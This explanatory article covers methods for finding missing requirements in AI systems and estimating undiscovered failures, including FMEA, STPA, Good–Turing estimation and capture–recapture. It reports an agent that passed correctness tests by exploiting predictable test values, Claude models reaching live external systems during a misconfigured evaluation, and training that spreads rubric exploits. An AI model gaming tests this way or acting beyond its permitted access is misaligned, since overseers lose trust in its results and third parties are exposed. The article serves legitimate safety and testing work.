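Developers can also look for new kinds of misbehaviour before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes doing this by running a candidate model in a simulation of real use and auditing its responses. Across four releases in the GPT-5 series, the method gave informative estimates of how often models would misbehave after release. Its main remaining difficulty is simulating the tools a model uses.

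### Analysing hazards in advance

When a first failure could injure someone, safety engineers can't wait for incident reports, so they go through the system step by step and ask how each part could fail. In failure mode and effects analysis, they score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide which failures to address first.

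*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the Radiation Planning Assistant, an AI tool that plans radiotherapy. Experts had already listed 68 possible failures of the tool in one study and 290 in another. Team members then used four language models to suggest more. The models produced 190 suggestions, of which 79 remained after the team removed any that were duplicate, irrelevant or too vague.

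Three of the 79 scored above 125, the threshold for high risk:

| Failure | Severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Staff skip a quality check because they assume the software has done it | 8 × 5 × 9 | 360 |
| Everyone assumes that someone else is responsible for checking | 8 × 4 × 8 | 256 |
| Nobody has the job of checking the outlines of organs and tumours | 6 × 4 × 8 | 192 |

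All three concern the people around the tool, so testing its plans would not reveal them. Staff at two South African hospital groups agreed that the risks were plausible, although their own procedures made them less likely. The top failure resembles one from an earlier analysis, in which staff skipped a check because they trusted the software too much. Nair and colleagues argue that the cause here is instead confusion among staff about whose job the check is.

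The study shows that language models can add to a long expert list, but it does not show that they are better at this than a third group of experts would have been. The models were poor at setting priorities. They gave the 79 failures an average score of 110, compared with 36 from the experts, mostly because they overestimated how severe the failures were and how hard they were to detect.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for failures in how the parts of a system control one another. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied its four steps to three AI systems, including a device that adjusts insulin doses:

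1. List what people could lose, such as a patient's life or privacy, and the conditions that could lead to each loss.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back.
3. For each action, ask what happens if the controller takes it, doesn't take it, takes it too early or late, or continues for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out what could cause each dangerous action.

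In the third step, the analyst generates cases almost mechanically. For the insulin device, these include a missing dose, a dose given when blood sugar is already low, a late dose and a dose that continues too long.

Another system warns doctors that a premature baby may have sepsis. Officially it only gives advice, but if a hospital requires doctors to follow it, the software in effect makes the decision. Measuring the warnings' accuracy would not reveal that change. Rismani and colleagues also found hazards that arise when developers retrain a model without updating its safeguards. They don't claim their list is exhaustive, and they did not measure how many hazards other methods would have missed.

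Analysts can turn each hazard into a new requirement by reversing it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does this for the hazard that a model becomes more capable than its safeguards can handle. The resulting requirement is that the system detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

### Missing requirements and false assumptions

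Some omissions can't be found by examining the specification. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) explains why by distinguishing what people want from what they wrote down, and the real environment from the one they assumed.

Their main example is a key-value store, a program that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. An AI agent asked to make one faster increased its speed about sixfold and passed every correctness test. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the agent's program stored only the pattern's starting number and regenerated each value when asked. It would have been useless with real data, such as customers' addresses.

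Two faults made this possible. Nobody had written that the program must keep whatever value a user supplies, which Krentsel and colleagues call a requirement gap. The tests also assumed predictable values, which is a model gap ("model" here means the assumed environment, not a language model). Realistic values would have exposed this particular trick, but the requirements would still have been incomplete.

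They distinguish both from an evaluation gap, in which a program breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions and the tests miss the violation. A proof can close an evaluation gap, but it takes the requirements and assumptions as given. Adding reviewers has the same weakness if they all work from the same documents.

| What someone discovers | Gap | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The program breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions | Evaluation | Fix the program and add a test |
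| The program meets every written requirement, but the people it serves reject the result | Requirement | Add the requirement and a test for it |
| Real conditions differ from the assumed ones in a way that matters | Model | Correct the assumption and the tests, and monitor the condition |

Searches within the specification can still hint at a requirement gap. When models disagree about a request, the author learns that the rules are unclear, but only the people with authority over the system can decide what they want. Often they don't know until they see a result. For example, a manager might not think to require approval for large refunds until an agent issues its first four-figure refund.

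A false assumption is harder to notice because the specification may be clear about it. Krentsel and colleagues cite Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations. In three of them, Claude models reached the internet and accessed the live systems of three organisations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a partner had configured the test environment incorrectly. A reviewer who searched the instructions for gaps would have found a definite statement about internet access and moved on, so someone had to test the connection to find the error.

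Both gaps can close if the task is narrow enough. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 pairs of inputs, and its designer can state the correct result for each. Even then, the specification is complete only about addition, not about other properties such as how hot the circuit gets.

### An order of work

Krentsel and colleagues recommend running cheap evaluations first and saving realistic, expensive ones for solutions that pass. The same principle gives a sensible order for the search. For the disk-cleaning agent, it could look like this:

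1. Write down the rules and the assumptions, such as "the user has a backup". Test the agent on each rule, and check each assumption on real computers.
2. Ask a tester who hasn't seen the rules to propose difficult folders. Any folder the rules don't cover becomes a question for the author.
3. Run several models on the same staged disks. Review the folders they treat most differently, along with a random sample of those they treat alike.
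4. Have a person clean up the same disks, and look for differences from the agent's results. For written answers with no reference solution, judges can compare answers without the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.
5. Carry out a hazard analysis with the people who will use and support the agent, before it can delete any real files.
6. Release it to a small group, keep copies of everything it deletes, and collect incident reports and "other" comments.

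A formal proof is worth considering only after the fourth step, when the rules have stopped changing often, and only for a rule that is precise and important. "Never delete anything in Documents" is a good candidate, but "don't lose anything the user can't replace" is too imprecise.

After each discovery, the author should decide which of the three gaps it belongs to, make the repair and rerun the earlier tests, because a new rule may contradict an old one. Logging every discovery, including repeats, helps the author judge how many cases remain. If the same few problems keep recurring, the search may be nearly finished, but if most discoveries are still new, there are probably many left to find.

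## Estimating how much is still missing

A log of discoveries that includes repeats supports two kinds of estimate. Good–Turing estimation estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next case belongs to a type not yet seen. Capture–recapture estimates the number of gaps no reviewer has found. Both use how often discoveries repeat, because a lack of new ones is by itself weak evidence that little is missing.

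### Why a quiet search proves little

A search can stop producing results before it has found everything. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) measured how many security flaws language models found in program files that contained a known number. In files written in C, Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the flaws when each file had one, but only 46% when each had nine. Someone who saw it report about four of the nine flaws and then stop could easily conclude that the file had no more.

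A thorough search can also stop finding new failures by chance. Suppose 50 rare types of failure each account for 1 in 1,000 failure reports. A sample of 400 reports has a 67% chance (0.999⁴⁰⁰) of missing any particular type, so about two-thirds of the 50 will still be unknown. These unknown types together make up more than 3% of future reports, yet there is about an even chance that the next 20 reports will contain nothing new.

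### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing devised the estimate while working to break the German Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, Turing had a simple demonstration of why it works, but Good later forgot the details. One short argument assumes that each report is an independent random draw from the same population:

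1. Suppose a type makes up a share p of all reports. The chance that the first N reports miss it and the next one belongs to it is p(1 − p)^N.
2. Adding this up over all types gives the average missing mass after N reports.
3. The chance that a type appears exactly once in N + 1 reports is (N + 1)p(1 − p)^N, because its one appearance could be in any of N + 1 positions.
4. Adding this up gives the average number of types seen once. Dividing by N + 1 gives the same sum as in step 2.

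The average missing mass after N reports therefore equals the average share of types seen once among N + 1 reports, an identity that *Forking* (2026) also states. The tester has only N reports, so the usual estimate is

missing mass ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / N

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that using N instead of N + 1 makes the estimate too high by at most 1/N on average.

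The same idea can be explained without algebra. If a tester hides one report at random and reads the rest, the hidden report will seem new only if its type appears in no other report. The share of reports whose type appears only once is therefore how often a report would seem new to someone who has seen all the others.

For example, suppose the disk-cleaning agent has produced 400 failure reports, and 18 types of failure appear exactly once. The estimated missing mass is 18/400, or 4.5%. The estimate is the same whether the other 382 reports cover 10 types or 100.

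This 4.5% is a share of failures. If the 400 failures came from 20,000 runs, a new type of failure should appear in about 18 of every 20,000 runs, or 0.09%. The estimate also depends on how people sort the reports. If a second reviewer decides that eight of the 18 types are really four types reported twice each, only 10 types with a single report remain, and the estimate falls to 2.5%. Reviewers can disagree about this, as they did about faulty benchmark tasks, so they should agree on a rule before counting. One practical rule is to count two failures as the same type if the same new instruction would prevent both.

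### How far off the estimate can be

Kalai and colleagues use the estimate to study how often a language model will invent facts, and they quote a limit on its error that holds for any population. With probability at least 1 − γ,

error ≤ 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

At 95% confidence, γ is 0.05.

| Reports | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 400 | 25.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 |
| 257,000 | 1.0 |

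With 400 reports, the 4.5% estimate is compatible with any missing mass from zero to about 30%. The range is wide because the formula has to hold even for the worst possible population.

Chang and colleagues compared approximate intervals that are much narrower. If N₁ types appear once and N₂ appear twice, the main one is

N₁/N ± 1.96 × √(N₁ + 2N₂) / N

If 10 types of failure appear twice in the example, the interval runs from 1.5% to 7.5%. The interval is more useful for a decision, but in a small sample it is not guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time.

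The formula also breaks down when no type appears just once or twice, which is when a tester most wants to use it. The interval then shrinks to zero, as if nothing could be missing. Chang and colleagues recommend switching to an interval based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, when √(N₁ + 2N₂) is small (they used a threshold of 2). This combined rule performed best overall in their simulations. With no type seen once, the upper end of the Poisson interval is about 3.7/N, or 0.9% for 400 reports.

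*Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) describes a more accurate way to estimate the probability of each type separately, but a tester who needs only the total probability of unseen types can still use Turing's formula.

### Counting gaps with two reviewers

If two people search a written rulebook independently, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how much they both missed. Good–Turing estimation doesn't suit this case because it needs repeated random observations, which a rulebook doesn't produce. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the overlap method to 1896, when the biologist C. G. J. Petersen used it to estimate the number of fish entering a Danish fjord. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) write in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* that software engineers have used it since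 1992 to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed.

Suppose Ana finds 24 gaps in the disk agent's rules, Ben finds 20, and 12 gaps are on both lists. Ben found 12 of Ana's 24, which suggests that he finds about half of all gaps. If his 20 are half of the total, there are 40:

estimated total = 24 × 20 / 12 = 40

The two lists contain 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different gaps, so an estimated 8 remain. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. Chapman's formula, a common correction for small samples, gives a total of 39.4, and its usual 95% interval runs from no remaining gaps to about 16. Webster and Kemp calculate that both formulas often underestimate the total.

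It is a more serious problem if Ana and Ben have the same blind spots. Suppose the rules have another 20 gaps about shared network drives, which neither of them has ever used. Their lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 8, but 28 gaps would remain.

The estimate can be just as misleading if the reviewers work independently but some gaps are much harder to find than others. Suppose there are 20 obvious gaps, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 40 obscure ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 22 gaps, with about 17 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 29, of which the reviewers have found 27. They would conclude that two gaps remain, when about 33 do.

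Other mistakes push the estimate up. If Ana reads only the permissions and Ben only the prohibitions, they will share few gaps and the estimate will be too high. The same happens if they describe a shared gap in different words and don't recognise the match. Missing three of their 12 shared gaps this way raises the estimate from 40 to 53. False entries on a list also inflate it. Takamatsu and colleagues searched the text of a very large computer-checked proof for uses of definitions and compared the results with a complete record of those uses. About 18% of the search's matches were false, and the capture–recapture estimate was 1.22 times the true number.

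*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites the finding that researchers with only two lists cannot directly test whether the lists are independent or whether every case was equally easy to find. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because a third is needed to check whether the other two are independent. For software inspections, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors.

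Another reviewer with a different background can check the estimate. If the estimate of 40 is right, Ana and Ben have already found 80% of the gaps. If Chloe, who administers office networks, then finds 10 gaps, about eight of them should already be on the list. If only three are, Ana and Ben probably tend to miss the same gaps. Two language models trained in similar ways would make a poor pair of reviewers for the same reason.

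Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method where the true count was known. Software agents took 316 to 353 actions per run while the systems that recorded them broke down and restarted. Two activity logs lost entries during the same breakdowns. Estimates based on those logs alone averaged 54 actions too few, and their 95% intervals contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of a different kind, the final state of the files and messages, raised this to 269. (Another 23 planned runs had technical problems. Counting them as failures gives 269 of 300.)

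Even with the third record, the method could fail without warning. When Theodoro simulated a 20% increase in the logs' losses of actions that left no trace in the final state, the share of intervals that contained the true count fell to 19%, although the intervals were hardly wider than before. An evaluator therefore has to judge from the design of the search whether the sources are likely to miss the same things.

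### An upper bound that holds on average

Software developers often want to know how many users will encounter a defect that testing missed, which matters more for a release than the number of defects. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes using the Good–Turing estimate for this and describes it as a conservative upper bound.

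Their model divides defects into two groups. Ordinary defects each have their own probability, while the rest come from a reservoir of so many rare defects that no two draws from it ever match. Any defect seen at least twice must therefore be ordinary. Under this model, the most likely size of the reservoir is the share of defects seen once. This estimate is slightly too high on average because it includes ordinary defects that happened to appear only once.

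Even if estimates are slightly too high on average, any single estimate can still be too low. The researchers simulated a program with 20 equally common defects and compared the estimate with the true missing mass.

| Observations | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
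| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

With 25 observations, the "upper bound" was too low in nearly half of the samples. With 100 observations, it was high enough in 89% of samples, mainly because all 20 defects had already appeared in about that many samples, so the true value was zero and no estimate could be too low. In the other samples, at least one defect was missing, so the true value was at least 5%. The estimate could reach 5% only if five or more defects had appeared exactly once, and on average only 0.6 had, so it must have been too low in almost all of these samples.

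Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and suggest adding a margin for sampling error. A developer who needs a real upper bound should use the upper end of an interval like those Chang and colleagues compared.

The estimate also needs data on how many users each defect affects. Automatic records can supply this, but a public list of bug reports doesn't. People usually file a defect once however many users it affects, so almost every defect on the list would look as if it had occurred once. Every observation in the simulation is an encounter with a defect, so to read the result as a share of users, a developer also has to count the users who had no problem.

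Some defects are hidden behind others. If the disk agent crashes whenever it opens a network drive, nobody will discover what it would delete there. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that hidden defects need no special treatment, because they can't affect more users than the defect that hides them. That is true, but the crash protects users only until someone fixes it. If it caused 40 of the 400 reports, it adds nothing to the count of defect types seen once. After the repair, all of those users could meet a new defect that the 4.5% estimate did not include, so a repair that opens up new behaviour calls for a new sample.

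### Situations with too few examples

An AI system may also be unreliable in situations that its data includes only once or twice. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the missing mass to cover them. They divide the world into states, such as "climbing stairs with the sensor tilted", and add up the probability of every state with fewer than τ examples in the data:

B(τ) = Σ P(x), over all states x with fewer than τ examples

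B(1) is the ordinary missing mass. The system's overall accuracy is then

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-covered states + B × accuracy in the others

For instance, if B is 20% and the system is right 95% of the time in well-covered states and 60% of the time elsewhere, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. This is a weighted average, although Pal and colleagues call it a ceiling on accuracy. Poor coverage limits overall accuracy only if the system does badly in poorly covered states, and a system that generalises well may not do badly there.

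Their main result is that about 95% of the probability lies in states with fewer than five examples. The share was 94.9% both in 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors and in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

The blind-spot mass depends heavily on how finely the states are divided. In a public set of 1,533 motion recordings, sorting by activity gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt made 44, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time, although the recordings were the same. Under the paper's method, it could not have exceeded about 20% even with 78 states, because 78 states with at most four recordings each hold at most 312 recordings.

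Pal and colleagues used a still finer division to get the 95% figure. The 1,674 wrist recordings cover 12 activities, so sorting them by activity alone would give a blind-spot mass of at most 2.9%. Reaching 95% takes at least 397 states. Because researchers have so much freedom in how they define the states, the match between the sensor data and the hospital data is weak evidence of a general pattern.

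The calculation also differs from the paper's summary, which calls the result a Good–Turing estimate. According to the methods section, all results use plug-in frequencies, meaning that a state's probability is its share of the sample. A state that never appears then has a probability of zero, so B(1) is always zero, however much is missing. The difference is smaller for B(5), where plug-in frequencies count the recordings in states seen one to four times and Good–Turing estimation also counts those in states seen exactly five times. The correction could therefore only raise the 95%, and the way the states were drawn is the bigger problem.

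The measure is still useful for comparing situations under one fixed division. A developer can choose the states according to what should change the system's behaviour, set τ to the number of examples each needs, and collect more data for the states that contribute most to the total.

### When to stop searching

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest testing until the estimate falls below the risk the developer will tolerate. Using the upper end of an interval is safer, but a tester who checks often enough, such as after every few reports, will probably catch the estimate when it is low by chance.

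A fresh batch of reports avoids this. The tester stops adding to the list of known types, collects a batch whose size was fixed in advance, and checks whether any report falls outside the list. If the missing mass were greater than m, the chance of k reports in a row with nothing new would be less than (1 − m)^k. Setting this to 5% gives the required batch size:

k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

If a new type does appear, the tester can add it and draw another batch, but each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If the missing mass stays just above 1%, one batch of 299 has about a 5% chance of containing nothing new, but the chance that at least one of eight batches contains nothing new is about a third. In its own experiment, *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) addresses this by drawing a fresh batch for each of up to eight checks and dividing a total error allowance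 of 5% among them. Doing the same here requires larger batches.

| Largest acceptable missing mass | Batch size for a single look | Batch size for up to eight looks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 505 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,073 |

It makes sense to draw a batch only once the Good–Turing estimate is far below the limit. If the limit is 1% and the true missing mass is 0.5%, a batch of 299 has only a 22% chance of containing nothing new. If the true missing mass is 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

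For the disk agent, the whole procedure could be:

1. Decide what counts as one type of failure and set the largest acceptable missing mass, say 1% of failures.
2. Collect failures from randomly chosen runs and record every repeat.
3. Keep improving the rules while the Good–Turing estimate is above about 0.1%.
4. Fix the list and draw a batch of 505 new failures. If any is of a new type, add it and return to step 2, with no more than eight batches in total.

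Changing the rules changes how the agent behaves, so the counts for steps 2 and 3 should restart after any major revision. A team that can't collect this many failures can still report the estimate with its interval, but it should not describe the search as complete.

Cost may be a better reason to stop collecting reports. At a missing mass of 4.5%, the next 100 failure reports will include four or five whose types are not yet on the list. The team can compare the value of learning about those failures with the cost of collecting the reports.

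### When no estimate is sound

All these calculations assume that the sample resembles future use. Hazard analysis and staged tests deliberately look for unusual cases, so a Good–Turing estimate from their results would reflect the testers' choices more than users' behavior. Randomly generated test inputs have the same limitation. A thousand reports from staff whose files all have English names provide no information about users whose files have Arabic names, and the interval around the estimate will not widen to account for those users.

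Even a good sample goes out of date, because a new version of the agent, a new operating system or a new group of customers can introduce failures that were impossible before. Combining reports from several versions doesn't help, because the result describes a mixture of versions that no user will ever have.

Training against a specification can make a gap much more common than an estimate of the missing mass suggests. If 1 in 1,000 of a model's answers exploits a gap in a rubric, a sample of 400 answers will probably miss it, and a missing mass of 0.1% may seem harmless. But training that rewards the exploit could spread it to most of the model's answers. An attacker who searches for gaps has a similar effect. The estimate measures only how often people run into a gap by accident.

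Finally, the missing mass gives every failure the same weight, however much harm it does. Pal and colleagues propose multiplying each state's probability by a measure of how much harm an error there would do, but nobody can assign a severity to a type of failure nobody has imagined. Suppose the disk agent destroys someone's only family photographs once in 10,000 runs. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 runs without a loss. Keeping a copy of everything the agent deletes would protect the photographs without an estimate.
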